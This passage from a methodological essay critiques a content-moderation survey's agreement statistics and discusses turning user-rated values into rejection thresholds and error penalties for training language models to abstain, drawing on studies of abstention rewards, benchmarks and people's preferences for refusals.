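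### Two figures that are hard to explain

Lammerts and colleagues say that alpha should be higher for the whole scale than for the separate outcomes. But on the open-ended scale, alpha is 0.92 for false negatives and 0.78 overall. They interpret the high agreement on errors as a strong consensus about harm, but they don't explain how alpha could be higher for one outcome than for the whole scale.

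If the alpha of 0.92 is the interval version, the typical ratings of the eight missed posts would have to be more than three times as spread out as different people's ratings of the same post. This seems unlikely when people chose their own numbers. At least 40% of participants also disputed the label of one of these posts, the call for a border wall. Slider ratings of the same eight posts had an alpha of only 0.14.

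The −0.31 for rejections is even stranger. Lammerts and colleagues call it systematic disagreement, but a large group can hardly disagree more than chance would predict. If half the participants love a decision and the other half hate it, the people within each half still agree with each other. For interval data, when m people each rate all N posts, the lowest possible alpha is

−(N − 1) / (N × (m − 1))

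Ana and Ben's −0.5 is the minimum for two people making two decisions. For 68 people and eight posts, the minimum is about −0.013. With eight posts, a value as low as −0.31 is possible only with three or fewer people.

The researchers may have used another version of alpha, since neither the thesis nor the later paper states which one they used. *krippendorffsalpha*, an article about software for calculating alpha, lists separate distance functions for nominal, ordinal, interval and ratio data. The ratio version squares (a − b) / (a + b), where a and b are two ratings, and is meant for positive numbers. If one person rates a decision at 10 and another rates it at −9, the result is 19² = 361. If the second rating is −90, the disagreement is much greater, but the result is only about 1.6.

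The researchers believed they had ratio data, so they may have chosen this version, which could produce odd values like these. This is only a guess, but someone could check it using the analysis code Lammerts published. If it is right, the overall figure of 0.78 is not trustworthy either.

Agreement on rejections is also low with the slider (alpha = 0.07), so the problem remains even without the −0.31. The rejected posts included both hateful and harmless ones, and participants were divided over the labels of two of them, a coarse joke about Pokémon (labelled harmless) and a remark about men, women and sexual consent (labelled hateful).

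Every threshold depends on the value of a rejection. On the open-ended scale, the values of true and false positives differ by about 35 points, so a 3.5-point error in the value of a rejection moves the threshold for flagging a post by 0.1.

### Low agreement may reflect real differences

Krippendorff developed alpha for content analysis, in which several people sort the same material into categories. Marzi, Balzano and Marchiori (2024) give interviews and digital media as examples of such material. If two people put the same interview answer in different categories, probably at least one of them misread it or the categories are unclear. But if two people give different ratings to the same moderation decision, both may be reporting their values accurately.

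A low alpha could mean that people chose numbers almost at random, or that they have stable but different opinions, so it doesn't show that the survey failed. A platform would need more data in the first case, while in the second it would have to decide whose threshold to use.

Averages can also be stable when individuals disagree. A standard formula for the reliability of an average of n people's ratings is

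nα / (1 + (n − 1)α)

The lowest slider figure in the table is 0.04, for true positives, and with 68 people the formula turns this into 0.74. If a second group of 68 rated the same eight posts, its average ratings should correlate with the first group's at about 0.74, even though any two individuals barely agree. The survey used medians, which may be somewhat more or less stable than averages.

### Comparing the two scales

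Convergent validity is evidence that two different instruments measure the same thing. Lammerts and colleagues took each post's median rating on the open-ended scale and on the slider, then calculated two correlations between the 40 pairs of medians. Spearman's correlation, which compares the posts' ranks on the two scales, was 0.98. Kendall's correlation, which is based on how often two posts are in the same order on both scales, was 0.89. If there were no ties, this means that about 94% of the pairs of posts were in the same order.

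Part of this agreement again comes from both scales separating correct decisions from errors. If both scales put all 16 correct decisions at the top, the eight rejections in the middle and the 16 errors at the bottom, but ordered the posts within each group at random, Spearman's correlation would still average 0.86 and Kendall's 0.66. The survey's correlations are well above these averages, so the two scales must also put the posts within these groups in a similar order.

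Different people used the two scales, so the high correlations are also good evidence that a new group of similar people would put the 40 decisions in roughly the same order.

Rank correlations don't measure the distances between values. If one scale gives four decisions the values 1, 2, 3 and 10, and another gives them 1, 4, 9 and 100, the rank correlation between the scales is 1. Yet the highest value is about three times the next one on the first scale and about 11 times on the second.

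The ratios from the SocialNet survey differ between the scales. The table shows each ratio measured from neutral, as in the researchers' formula, and from the rating of a rejection, as the threshold requires.

| Ratio | Open-ended scale | Slider |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a false positive ÷ benefit of a true positive, from neutral | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| The same, from a rejection | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| Cost of a false negative ÷ benefit of a true negative, from neutral | 0.77 | 0.72 |
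| The same, from a rejection | 0.57 | 0.45 |

The scales nearly agree in the third row, but in the other rows the open-ended ratio is about 26% to 40% higher. All the ratios are below 1, so both scales support the finding that participants rated correct decisions more strongly than errors. The correlations can't show which scale is closer to the right ratio.

Lammerts and colleagues also report a Mann–Whitney test, which checks whether the numbers in one group tend to be higher than those in another. It found no significant difference between the scales. But slider ratings are higher than open-ended ratings for correct decisions and lower for errors, so the differences can cancel out, and the test could easily miss a large difference in the ratios.

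A more basic limitation is that both groups answered the same question about agreement with SocialNet's decisions. If people rate how obviously right a decision is instead of how much it matters, they will probably do so on both scales, and the correlation will be high anyway. Lammerts had experts review the survey plan, but they were his supervisors. Comparing the results with those from a different kind of question, such as a standard gamble, would have tested validity better.

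### Sample size

The survey's 68 people per scale match the usual formula for estimating a percentage:

n = z² × p × (1 − p) / e²

Here z is 1.645 for 90% confidence, e is the margin of 0.1, and p is 0.5, the value that requires the most people. The result is 67.7, which rounds up to 68. With 68 people chosen at random from a population, researchers can estimate to within about ten percentage points the share who find a post hateful.

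For a median rating, the formula gives a margin in ranks rather than in points on the scale. When the 68 ratings are sorted by size, the population's median should lie between roughly the 27th and the 42nd. If those two ratings are 18 and 22, the estimate is precise, but if they are 5 and 50, the same sample size gives an estimate that is almost useless for setting a threshold. The researchers don't report such intervals for the medians or for the five values.

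Recruiting more people also wouldn't make up for having only eight posts per outcome. If the median rating of the border wall post was zero, leaving out that one post would raise the ratio for false negatives, measured from a rejection, from 0.57 to 0.66. Lammerts suggests repeating the survey with more people and additional sets of posts.

### Demographic differences

Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues (2023) say that judgements of hate speech depend strongly on people's beliefs, characteristics and demographics. If values also differ between groups, a threshold based on one population may not suit another.

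Lammerts compared ratings on the open-ended scale by participants' sex, student status, continent, nationality, language and ethnicity, but left out age because almost everyone was in their twenties. He found no significant differences between men and women, and only a few for the other characteristics. He concluded that people from different groups tended to judge the decisions in the same way.

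With six characteristics and 40 posts, there were 240 tests. Of these, 24 were significant at the 5% level, whereas chance alone would produce about 12. The extra 12 are hard to interpret because several of the characteristics overlap. Most people who speak Polish, for example, will also be Polish nationals, so a single difference can appear in more than one test.

Some topics showed more differences than others. Four of the five posts about building a border wall showed a difference for at least one characteristic. Nationalities differed most on the call for a wall that SocialNet left up. Lammerts compared South African, Polish, Portuguese and Spanish participants two groups at a time, and four of the six comparisons were significant after he corrected for the number of tests.

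He also averaged each person's ratings for each outcome and tested whether the averages differed between groups. Ratings of false positives differed significantly by nationality, language and ethnicity, while ratings of false negatives didn't differ significantly by any of the six characteristics. This suggests that groups may want different thresholds for flagging posts, but the evidence is weak because he ran many tests on the averages too.

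The lack of differences elsewhere is also weak evidence. Only five participants were from Spain, so a test could detect only a very large difference between them and other participants. Lammerts calls the demographic results only indicative and expects larger samples to reveal more differences, especially between nationalities.

### Checks for a stronger study

The survey did not include a retest, in which the same people answer the questions again later. Lammerts says he lacked the time and money. A retest would help explain the low agreement within each outcome. If one person's ratings imply a threshold of 0.75 in March and 0.74 in April, and another's imply 0.45 both times, the two people hold different values. If their thresholds swap, the ratings are mostly noise. A cheaper version would repeat five of the 40 posts at the end of the same survey, although people might remember their earlier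 answers.

Researchers could also calculate how uncertain the threshold itself is with a bootstrap, which treats the data they have as if it were the whole population and draws new samples from it:

1. Draw 68 participants at random from the original 68, allowing the same person to appear more than once.
2. Draw eight posts for each outcome in the same way.
3. Recalculate the medians, the five values and the threshold.
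4. Repeat this several thousand times and find the range that contains the middle 90% of the thresholds.

The software in *krippendorffsalpha* can bootstrap alpha, but an interval for alpha wouldn't show how far off the threshold might be. A platform could use the estimated threshold if its interval ran from 0.3 to 0.4, but an interval from 0.1 to 0.8 would mean that the survey had not settled where to set it. The interval would be too narrow if the bootstrap didn't resample the posts, because it would treat the eight posts in the survey as the only ones that matter.

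The most direct check is whether the values predict what people choose. Suppose participants compare two settings for the same 100 suspicious posts, of which 70 are hateful and 30 are harmless. With the first setting, SocialNet ranks all 100 lower. With the second, it ranks 60 lower (54 hateful and six harmless) and sends the other 40 to a moderator. The first setting catches 16 more hateful posts without a moderator but wrongly penalises 24 more harmless ones.

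If a rejection is worth 0 and a true positive is worth 1, the first setting is better when 16 is more than 24k, which means k is below 0.67. The survey's estimates of k for flagging are 0.52 on the open-ended scale and 0.37 on the slider, so both predict that a typical participant would choose the first setting. If most people chose the second, the ratings would have understated the harm of false positives.

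This choice would still be hypothetical. A platform could instead let users set the threshold for their own feeds and change it whenever they liked. After a few weeks, researchers could compare each person's setting with the threshold calculated from their ratings. This test would work better for hate speech that users see than for harmless posts the system hides, because users can't easily notice what is missing from their feeds. Researchers would have to show users a sample of the hidden posts before they settled on a threshold.

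## Using survey values to train a model

After training, an operator can convert survey values into a confidence threshold and reject every answer below it. During training, a developer can convert them into points for each outcome, and the model learns when to abstain by gaining and losing these points.

| | Threshold on a finished model | Points during training |
|---|---|---|
| What the values become | A rejection threshold, τ | An error penalty, λ |
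| What else is necessary | Confidences that match how often the model is right | Many questions with known answers, and a training run |
| What happens if the values change | The operator moves the threshold | The developer usually has to train the model again |

Sayin and colleagues say thresholds are the most common approach in their experience of business software, while built-in abstention is still largely academic. But some language model providers don't reveal their models' confidence, so an operator who uses one of these models can't apply a threshold and depends on the abstention the developer trained into it.

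### From survey values to an error penalty

Developers who train language models to abstain often use a ternary reward, which has three levels: 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for a wrong answer. To convert survey values into this form, subtract V_r from all three, so that abstaining is worth 0. Then divide by V_c − V_r, so that a correct answer is worth 1. A wrong answer is now worth −λ, where

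λ = (V_r − V_w) / (V_c − V_r) = τ / (1 − τ)

This is the ratio k from the threshold formula.

For SocialNet's decisions that a post was hateful, the survey's open-ended ratings give a penalty of

λ = (−4.82 + 16.69) / (18.15 + 4.82) = 11.87 / 22.97 ≈ 0.52

A wrong flag therefore loses about half a point, and the threshold is 0.34. If people instead wanted a threshold of 0.9, λ would be 0.9 / 0.1 = 9.

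A developer can also reward abstention and leave wrong answers at 0. If a correct answer earns 1, the reward for abstaining is τ. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for abstaining can greatly reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models.

A moderation model needs more than one λ, because it can be right or wrong in two ways. The same calculation for posts that SocialNet allowed gives a λ of 0.57. It would be a mistake, though, to give every correct decision 1 point and use the two penalties side by side. Measured from a rejection, participants valued a true negative at 41.14 and a true positive at only 22.97. Dividing everything by 22.97 keeps this difference:

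| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| True positive | 1 |
| False positive | −0.52 |
| True negative | 1.79 |
| False negative | −1.01 |
| Rejection | 0 |

With these rewards, flagging a post is better than allowing it when the probability that it is hateful is above 0.53. With 1 point for every correct decision, that boundary would drop to 0.49. In both cases the model never gains by abstaining, because at least one of the other two options, flagging or allowing, always has a positive expected reward.

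### Putting the penalty in the question

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the best-known argument for penalising errors. It compares language models to students taking an exam where a wrong answer and a blank both score zero, so guessing can only help. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks examined in the paper gave no credit for "I don't know".

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes that each test question should state a confidence target, t, and that a wrong answer should lose t / (1 − t) points. This is the formula for λ, with t as the threshold. (The paper lists a penalty of 2 for a target of 0.75, but its formula gives 3.) The proposal is for scoring tests, and the paper does not train a model with it.

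Kalai and colleagues write that the penalty would ideally reflect real harm, but they call this impractical because harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. They would accept arbitrary or even random targets as long as the question includes them. Such targets are reasonable for a general benchmark, which can test whether a model follows the target it is given. A company with one application still has to pick a target, and it could survey its users to choose one.

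Stating a penalty may not be enough to change what a model does. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) told 11 leading models of the time that they would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer and that they could abstain. The questions covered school mathematics, medicine and graduate-level science. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong. At a penalty of 100 points, a model should answer only when it is at least 99% sure, so most of the models would have scored better by never answering.

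### Training with different penalties

Mohamadi and colleagues then used the penalty in training, a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, on 80,000 logic puzzles about people who either always lie or always tell the truth, and tested it on 10,000 more. They trained separate copies with λ set to 0, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 and tried to keep everything else the same.

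With no penalty, the model almost never abstained and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. With λ at 1, it got fewer than 2% wrong and abstained on about 60% of the hard puzzles but only 10% of the easy ones. With λ at 10, more than 99% of its answers were right. With λ at 20, it abstained on everything.

The researchers also trained a larger model, Qwen3.5-4B, on difficult mathematics problems. The last two columns show the average score per problem, calculated from their results, when the actual penalty for an error is 1 or 10 points.

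| λ in training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Score if an error costs 1 | Score if an error costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | About 0% | 0.77 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.3% | About 6% | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% | 0.60 | 0.35 |

In each of the last two columns, the model trained with the matching penalty scores highest. The most cautious model answers about a quarter fewer problems correctly than the model trained with λ at 1.

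### Who chose the penalties

Mohamadi and colleagues suggest a λ of 1 for homework help and 100 for medical diagnosis, but only as illustrations. They call the choice of λ empirical and recommend looking at a model's error and abstention rates on test data, along with the reward expected in use. Those rates show how a given λ affects the model, but someone still has to decide how bad an error is.

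In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer factual questions. They set λ to 1 by default and say that the weight on abstention depends on the needs of the deployment. On one benchmark, with retrieved documents available, TruthRL cut wrong answers from 43.5% to 19.4% and raised correct ones from 48.8% to 56.6%. A version with no separate reward level for abstaining got 60.3% right and 39.5% wrong. TruthRL is therefore better whenever λ is above about 0.18, so it would be better even at the low penalty from the SocialNet ratings.

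Later papers also use values that researchers picked. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) draws training targets at random between 0 and 0.9, and a user states the target when asking a question. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) uses a fixed set of thresholds from 0.60 to 0.95. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) sets penalties around the point where the researchers expected a model to stop answering. None of these papers, including the two from 2025, took its penalty from a survey.

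Benchmark designers make the same choice. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that four widely used benchmarks, MMLU, HellaSwag, HumanEval and GSM8K, give no credit for abstaining, which amounts to a λ of 0. AA-Omniscience, a 6,000-question test of factual knowledge, subtracts a point for each wrong answer, which implies a threshold of 0.5. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) report in *AA-Omniscience* that only three of 36 models scored above zero when the benchmark launched, so a model that never answered would have scored zero and come fourth.

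Claude 4.1 Opus came first with a score of 4.8 on a scale from −100 to 100. It got 36% of the questions right and about 31% wrong, so with a penalty of 4 it would have scored about −89. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) uses that stricter penalty to test products that look up answers in documents. The providers did not know about the penalty, so the test measures how readily their products abstain in ordinary use.

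| Chosen by | Purpose | λ | τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | Training | 1 | 0.50 |
| Mohamadi and colleagues | Training | 0 to 20 | 0 to 0.95 |
| He and colleagues | Training | 0 to 9 | 0 to 0.90 |
| Terven and colleagues | Training and testing | 1.5 to 19 | 0.60 to 0.95 |
| Jackson and colleagues | Benchmark | 1 | 0.50 |
| *Why RAGs Hallucinate* | Benchmark | 4 | 0.80 |

### When the penalty has no effect

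Training can remove the effect of even a well-chosen λ. GRPO, a common training algorithm, generates several answers to the same question and reinforces those with above-average rewards. It subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation.

Suppose a group contains four wrong answers and four abstentions. If λ is 1, the average is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so each wrong answer gets a normalized value of −1 and each abstention gets 1. If λ is 9, the average is −4.5 and the standard deviation is 4.5, so the normalized values are again −1 and 1, and the model receives the same signal for both penalties.

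He and colleagues show that λ loses its effect in every group with only two different rewards. Groups with all three outcomes can preserve the effect, but they were rare in training and became rarer. This helps explain why an earlier attempt to train one model for many targets failed. It also means that a developer could work for months on a survey and then lose most of the result when the algorithm performs its division. Mohamadi and colleagues used a version of the algorithm that leaves out the division, and their penalties did change the models' behavior.

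He and colleagues also left it out. To keep large penalties from dominating, they gradually scaled down the rewards for high targets. This scaling doesn't change when a model should answer. As the target in the question rose from 0.1 to 0.9, their smaller model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and the accuracy of its answers from about 68% to 81%.

This would let an operator change the threshold without another training run, but the model doesn't reliably reach the target. At a target of 0.9, its average accuracy was 81%, and it did worst on obscure facts. On SimpleQA-Verified, a test of such facts, even the larger model fell short of its targets by an average of 37 percentage points. An operator who wants 90% accuracy would have to measure the model's actual accuracy with 0.9 in the question.

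### When the model stops answering

A high penalty can teach a model to abstain on everything. Suppose it gets a share p of the questions right but can't yet tell which ones. On average, answering then loses points when

λ > p / (1 − p)

Bottman and Oblomkov tested this with a small model that got 70.1% of its school mathematics problems right before training. The formula gives a limit of 2.34. The model continued to answer at a penalty of about 2.9, but at about 9.4 it answered almost nothing by the end of both training runs. A survey that produced a threshold of 0.9, and so a λ of 9, would have put the penalty close to this higher value.

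The model kept answering slightly above the limit because training also made its answers more accurate. For this to happen, according to Bottman and Oblomkov, answering has to start earning a positive average reward before the model stops trying. Mohamadi and colleagues saw something similar with λ at 10. Their puzzle model abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles around step 80 of training, but on only 10% by step 300.

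One remedy is to start with a small penalty and raise it once the model has improved. Bottman and Oblomkov tried an equivalent schedule on logic problems, where they wanted a model to keep attempting proofs it could get wrong. When they started with an easy setting, the model kept choosing the honest answer in at least 67% of cases. When they used the strict setting from the beginning, the share fell to between 4% and 15% before partly recovering. They did not test this schedule on abstention.

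### Survey errors and unlike tasks

Any error in a survey carries over into λ. On the SocialNet scale, raising or lowering the value of a rejection by 3.5 points moves λ for flagging from 0.52 to 0.79 or 0.32. Survey errors matter most when the threshold is close to 1, because λ rises steeply there.

Changing a finished model's threshold from 0.91 to 0.95 is a small adjustment to one setting. In training, these thresholds correspond to penalties of about 10 and 20. On the logic puzzles, the lower penalty produced a cautious model, while the higher one produced a model that never answered. A survey of 68 people is unlikely to measure a threshold precisely enough to distinguish 0.91 from 0.95.

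In the mathematics results, if the true penalty for an error is 1 point, the model trained with λ at 10 scores 0.21 points per problem lower than the matching model. If the true penalty is 10 points, the model trained with no penalty scores 0.61 points per problem lower than the matching model. On these figures, leaving out the penalty when errors are serious does more damage than exaggerating it when they are mild, as long as the model doesn't stop answering.

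A single λ also can't suit tasks with different stakes. Suppose half of a model's training questions have a penalty of 1 and the other half a penalty of 100, but nothing in the questions shows which applies. The model can only respond to the average, 50.5, which gives a threshold of 0.98. It would then refuse to help with most homework because of the high penalty for errors on medical questions.

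Mohamadi and colleagues tried to train one model for all penalties by stating the penalty, from 0 to 10, in each problem. The model's abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points across penalties, compared with 34 for models trained separately. A model trained with the average penalty, 3.6, did slightly better than this model. Separate models work, but a platform that wants different thresholds for insults and threats would have to train and maintain one for each.

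### Keeping the values outside the model

Terven and colleagues compared two methods. One trains the model itself to abstain. The other leaves the model unchanged and trains a separate selector to estimate the probability that an answer is right, and the system shows the answer only if that probability is above τ. The selector learns from right and wrong answers, not from penalties, so an operator can change τ later.

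The experiments used Qwen3-14B and two sets of trivia and search questions. The baseline was the original model's calibrated judgment of whether its own answer was true. On the trivia questions, the selector raised the share of questions answered from 20.2% to 30.9% and cut the share of those answers that were wrong from 23.0% to 14.5%. The changes to reinforcement learning brought no consistent gain.

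The comparison somewhat favours the selector, which learned from 2,000 questions, while the reinforcement learning runs used only 504. The selector failed to transfer to the search questions. It beat the baseline there, but its average score was below zero, so never answering would have scored higher. The researchers had calibrated it on the trivia questions and did not recalibrate it for the search questions.

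When the values come from a survey as small as SocialNet's, a selector or a plain threshold still seems safer. A second survey could easily give a different λ, and the operator could then correct the threshold the same day. The developer would have to recalibrate for each new kind of question, but that takes much less work than retraining the model.

Survey values can also help decide which examples people should label for training. Developers often use uncertainty sampling, which picks the cases where a model's top two answers are almost equally likely. If errors are much worse than rejections, the system will reject most of those cases anyway. *Value-Aware Active Learning* (Sayin, Yang and colleagues, 2023) instead picks cases where the model's confidence is close to the rejection threshold.

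In one test on hate speech, with k set to 8, this gave a value of 0.502 per tweet, compared with 0.408 for random selection and 0.191 for uncertainty sampling. But on a set of Wikipedia texts with k set to 4, random selection reached 0.530 and the new method only 0.438. The researchers chose these values of k themselves. A developer who took k from a survey would be labelling examples for one particular threshold, and if a later survey moved the threshold far enough, many of those examples would be poorly chosen for the new one.

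## Whether survey values are the right target

Even a survey that measures people's ratings perfectly could lead a developer to build a system that serves those people badly, if they rate misleading answers highly or give low ratings to refusals that would have protected them. Several experiments with language models suggest that people do both.

### Choosing a known falsehood

In *Fool Me, Fool Me*, Bar-Or Nirman, Weizman and Azaria (2024) ran four experiments with a total of 300 people in the United States. In one, 74 participants each compared five pairs of ChatGPT responses. Each pair showed the same response twice, once plain and once with true statements in bold and false ones crossed out. Participants preferred the plain version 60% of the time (the abstract gives 61%).

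Another 75 people made the same choices, but then had to judge whether a sentence in their preferred version was true, false or not a factual claim. Anyone who got it wrong had to wait 30 seconds before trying again. The plain version's share fell to 51%. The markings showed the answer, so they became more useful once a mistake led to even a short wait.

Participants commented that plain text looked neater, so they may have preferred it without preferring falsehoods. The other two experiments tested the preference for falsehoods more directly, using questions about events too recent for ChatGPT to know about. Participants chose between a response saying that ChatGPT might not know the answer and one that confidently gave false information. The instructions explained this difference, yet participants picked the falsehood in 69.6% of their choices. A new group, who also had to judge whether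 a sentence was true, still picked the falsehood 68% of the time.

Anyone setting a threshold from these survey choices would conclude that an error is better than a rejection, so the system should never decline to answer.

There are reasons to doubt the result, though. For the experiment with the 69.6% figure, the main text gives 247 choices for the falsehood and 108 for admitted ignorance, but a table that splits the choices by gender reverses these numbers. The table is probably wrong, since the abstract and a later comparison agree with the main text.

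In the last experiment, people with a bachelor's degree chose the falsehood 76% of the time. Everyone else chose it 15% of the time, but there were only about 11 of them. Participants in the same experiment rated the statement that ChatGPT should provide information even if it is incorrect 1.25 out of 5 on average. Bar-Or Nirman and colleagues compare the participants to people who believe in healthy food and then choose junk food. About 85% of those who chose the falsehood went on to judge the sentence correctly, so they weren't clicking at random.

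The participants also had no use for the answers. Someone who has just read that an answer is false can't act on it by mistake, so the experiment left out the harm that makes errors serious.

### Rating answers without knowing which are false

A later experiment compared the same outcomes without telling participants which answers were false. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 Americans 18 questions each on subjects such as health, law and finance. Half of the answers were false. Some participants saw no refusals, while others saw two or four, with or without a short explanation.

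In every group that saw refusals, participants were most satisfied with correct answers, then with false ones, and least satisfied with refusals. They partly noticed the errors, rating the false answers about 0.8 points lower for accuracy on a five-point scale. But an unexplained refusal got about 1.2 out of 5 for satisfaction, close to the lowest possible rating.

Participants gave a higher average rating to a system that never refused (3.38) than to one that gave two explained refusals (3.21), a difference that was only just statistically significant. The first system gave nine correct answers and nine false ones, and the second gave eight of each. If a correct answer is worth 1, a refusal 0 and an error −k, the first system is worth 9 − 9k and the second 8 − 8k, so the second is better whenever k is above 1. The second system's refusals also did not lead participants to rate its remaining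 answers as more accurate.

Unlike participants in this experiment, those in the SocialNet survey ranked errors below rejections. They could read each post and judge the decision, whereas people who ask a question often can't tell whether the answer is right. SocialNet also sent rejected posts to a moderator, while the refusals in this experiment left people without an answer. People might rate a refusal higher if a librarian answered their question the next day.

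### When people stop saying "I don't know"

AI advice can also change how willing people are to admit that they don't know something. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026), a preprint, reports five experiments with 3,132 participants. The researchers asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle, and always let participants decline to answer. They chose questions that their AI model almost always got wrong, so that following its advice could not be a sensible way to find the answer.

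In one experiment, participants declined to answer 44% of the questions without AI, but only 3% when they could ask for AI advice. In an earlier version, which used a live model that sometimes failed to respond, the figures were 36% and 6%. Across the conditions without payments for accuracy, access to AI cut the share of correct answers from 27.5% to 9.2%. In the experiment that measured confidence, access to AI raised it from about 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale.

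The questions were unusual, and Marcoccia and colleagues did not test whether people would behave the same way with an AI that is usually right, or ask anyone to rate a system's refusals. But if easy answers make people less willing to say "I don't know", they may also make people less patient with a system that says it. A survey could then produce a low value for rejection partly because its respondents are used to systems that rarely reject.

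What people accept from AI is also a poor guide to what helps them. In *Know What Not To Know*, Papenmeier, Hienert and colleagues (2023) found that a classifier's suggested labels can sway people on ambiguous cases without their noticing. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, a trial with 2,302 people in the UK, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) found that the advice did not improve participants' well-being.

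### Raters seldom bear the cost

If SocialNet hides a harmless post, the post's author loses readers. If it leaves up a threat, the person threatened may be in danger. Survey participants lose nothing in either case, so they may not take these harms seriously enough.

Barnoy (2026), in *Hybrid Moderation in Practice*, analysed a company's survey of 863 registered users of a commenting platform, who judged 10 comments from AOL's comment sections, two from each of five categories of abuse. Users were most lenient about doxxing (publishing someone's private details), voting to leave those comments up 84% of the time, compared with 54% for hate speech. The person whose details appear in a comment has far more to lose than the people reading it. But the survey used only two comments per category and didn't show the surrounding conversation, so the difference may come from the particular comments.

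Researchers can make raters bear some of the consequences by paying them for accuracy. In three of their experiments, Marcoccia and colleagues gave some participants 10 cents for a correct answer, took away 10 cents for a wrong one and paid nothing for declining to answer. This is an error penalty of 1, so participants should have answered only when at least 50% sure.

The payments had a modest effect. In the experiment that reminded participants of the payments before every question, the share of questions they declined rose from 32% to 41% without AI and from 2% to 8% with it. With AI and payments, participants got 16% of questions right and about 76% wrong, losing an average of 6 cents per question. Without AI, they lost about half a cent per question.

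These losses don't show that the participants placed too little value on avoiding errors. In another experiment with the same payments, participants with access to AI were 73.5% confident on average but got only 17% of the questions right. Someone who is 73.5% sure should answer when the penalty is 1. Their mistake was overestimating their chance of being right, so larger payments might have had little effect unless they also made people check the AI's advice.

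This is a reason for surveys to tell respondents the chance of an error, as the standard gamble does, instead of inferring their values from their behavior. There is also a case for asking people who aren't affected by the errors. An author whose post has just disappeared knows what that is like, but may give too little thought to the people whom a more lenient system would expose to abuse. This is partly why we don't let crime victims set the sentence. Raters need to understand the harm, but they can do so without having experienced it.

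### Answers shift with the wording

The values a survey is meant to measure may also not exist until people answer it. In *Reversals of Preferences between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971), the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people two bets, one with a good chance of a small win and another with a smaller chance of a larger win. Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one, so no single ranking of the bets explains both their choices and their prices.

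Small changes in wording also affect how people rate refusals. Nahar and colleagues added a brief explanation to some refusals, saying that the AI had found either conflicting information or too little relevant information. When participants saw two refusals among the 18 responses, the explanation raised the average rating from 1.23 to 1.91. When they saw four, it raised the average only from 1.24 to 1.41, which was not statistically significant.

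Part of this variation is no problem for a survey. An explained refusal can reasonably have a different value from an unexplained one, because the user learns why there is no answer, so a developer should ask about the kind of refusals the system will give. The effect of frequency is harder to deal with. If explained refusals lose value as they become more common, V_r depends on how often the system refuses, which depends on the threshold that V_r is supposed to set. A developer could choose a threshold, measure how often the system refuses, ask people about refusals at that frequency, use their answers to set a new threshold, and repeat until the threshold stops changing.

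When different wordings describe the same outcome, researchers can run several versions of the survey and report all the thresholds. If five reasonable versions give thresholds between 0.75 and 0.85, people have no exact threshold, but the range is narrow enough for a developer to use. Even a range from 0.6 to 0.95 would rule out the threshold of zero implied by accuracy. A range from 0.1 to 0.95 would give almost no guidance, and the developer should admit that the choice is their own.

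### An average can override the people most harmed

Suppose 100 people, five of them members of a small religious group, rate decisions about hateful posts that target the group. Everyone values leaving up a harmless post at 1 and a rejection at 0. The five members put the harm of a missed hateful post at 19, and the other 95 people put it at 1.

| Whose values | Harm of a missed post | Threshold for allowing a post |
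|---|---|---|
| The 95 others | 1 | 0.50 |
| The five targeted people | 19 | 0.95 |
| Average of everyone's values | 1.9 | 0.66 |
| Median of everyone's thresholds | – | 0.50 |

At the average threshold, the system allows posts it rates as 66% likely to be harmless, although the five targeted people would want a moderator to check those posts. The median is even worse for these five, because it gives the same result as a survey that left them out.

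Opinions also differ between countries. In *Ideology and free speech values predict content moderation preferences*, Theocharis, Kosmidis and colleagues (2026) showed 13,475 people in 10 countries a post calling for the punishment of "filthy animals". They varied whether the post attacked someone for their ethnic group, gender or sexual orientation. Overall, 72% wanted the platform to remove the post or suspend the account, ranging from 56% in the United States to 82% in France. Among Americans, 14% wanted the platform to do nothing.

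Answers also differed widely within countries. People on the right were less likely than people on the left to support removal or suspension in eight of the 10 countries, with no clear difference in South Africa and Slovakia. How people weighed free speech against protection from harm predicted their answers in all 10. In the United States and Sweden, support was about 30 percentage points higher among people near the protection end of that scale than among those near the free speech end.

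Most of the SocialNet participants lived in South Africa or Poland. Theocharis and colleagues found that South Africa was among the countries with the strongest support for removing a clearly hateful post, so American participants might have given quite different ratings. But someone can want clearly hateful posts removed and still want a system to be 95% sure before it removes one.

Users and professional moderators can also disagree. Barnoy reports that the professionals approved five of the 10 AOL comments, while the platform's AI system marked seven for publication. Users voted to publish in 66% of their decisions. Of the 863 users, 523 agreed more often with the AI and 118 more often with the professionals, although agreement with both was low after allowing for chance.

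When SocialNet participants valued a rejection, they may have imagined a moderator who shared their own standards. If a professional would block a comment that users would leave up, passing it to the professional is worth less to users than they expected.

Any shared threshold overrides some people's preferences, including one that a company chooses without a survey, but a survey makes it possible to see whose. In the example above, researchers could publish the targeted group's threshold beside everyone else's. The platform could then use 0.95 for posts about that group and 0.5 for other disputes, or set thresholds by country. It would have to justify any extra weight it gave to the five people, but it could use the ratings to measure how much difference that weight makes.

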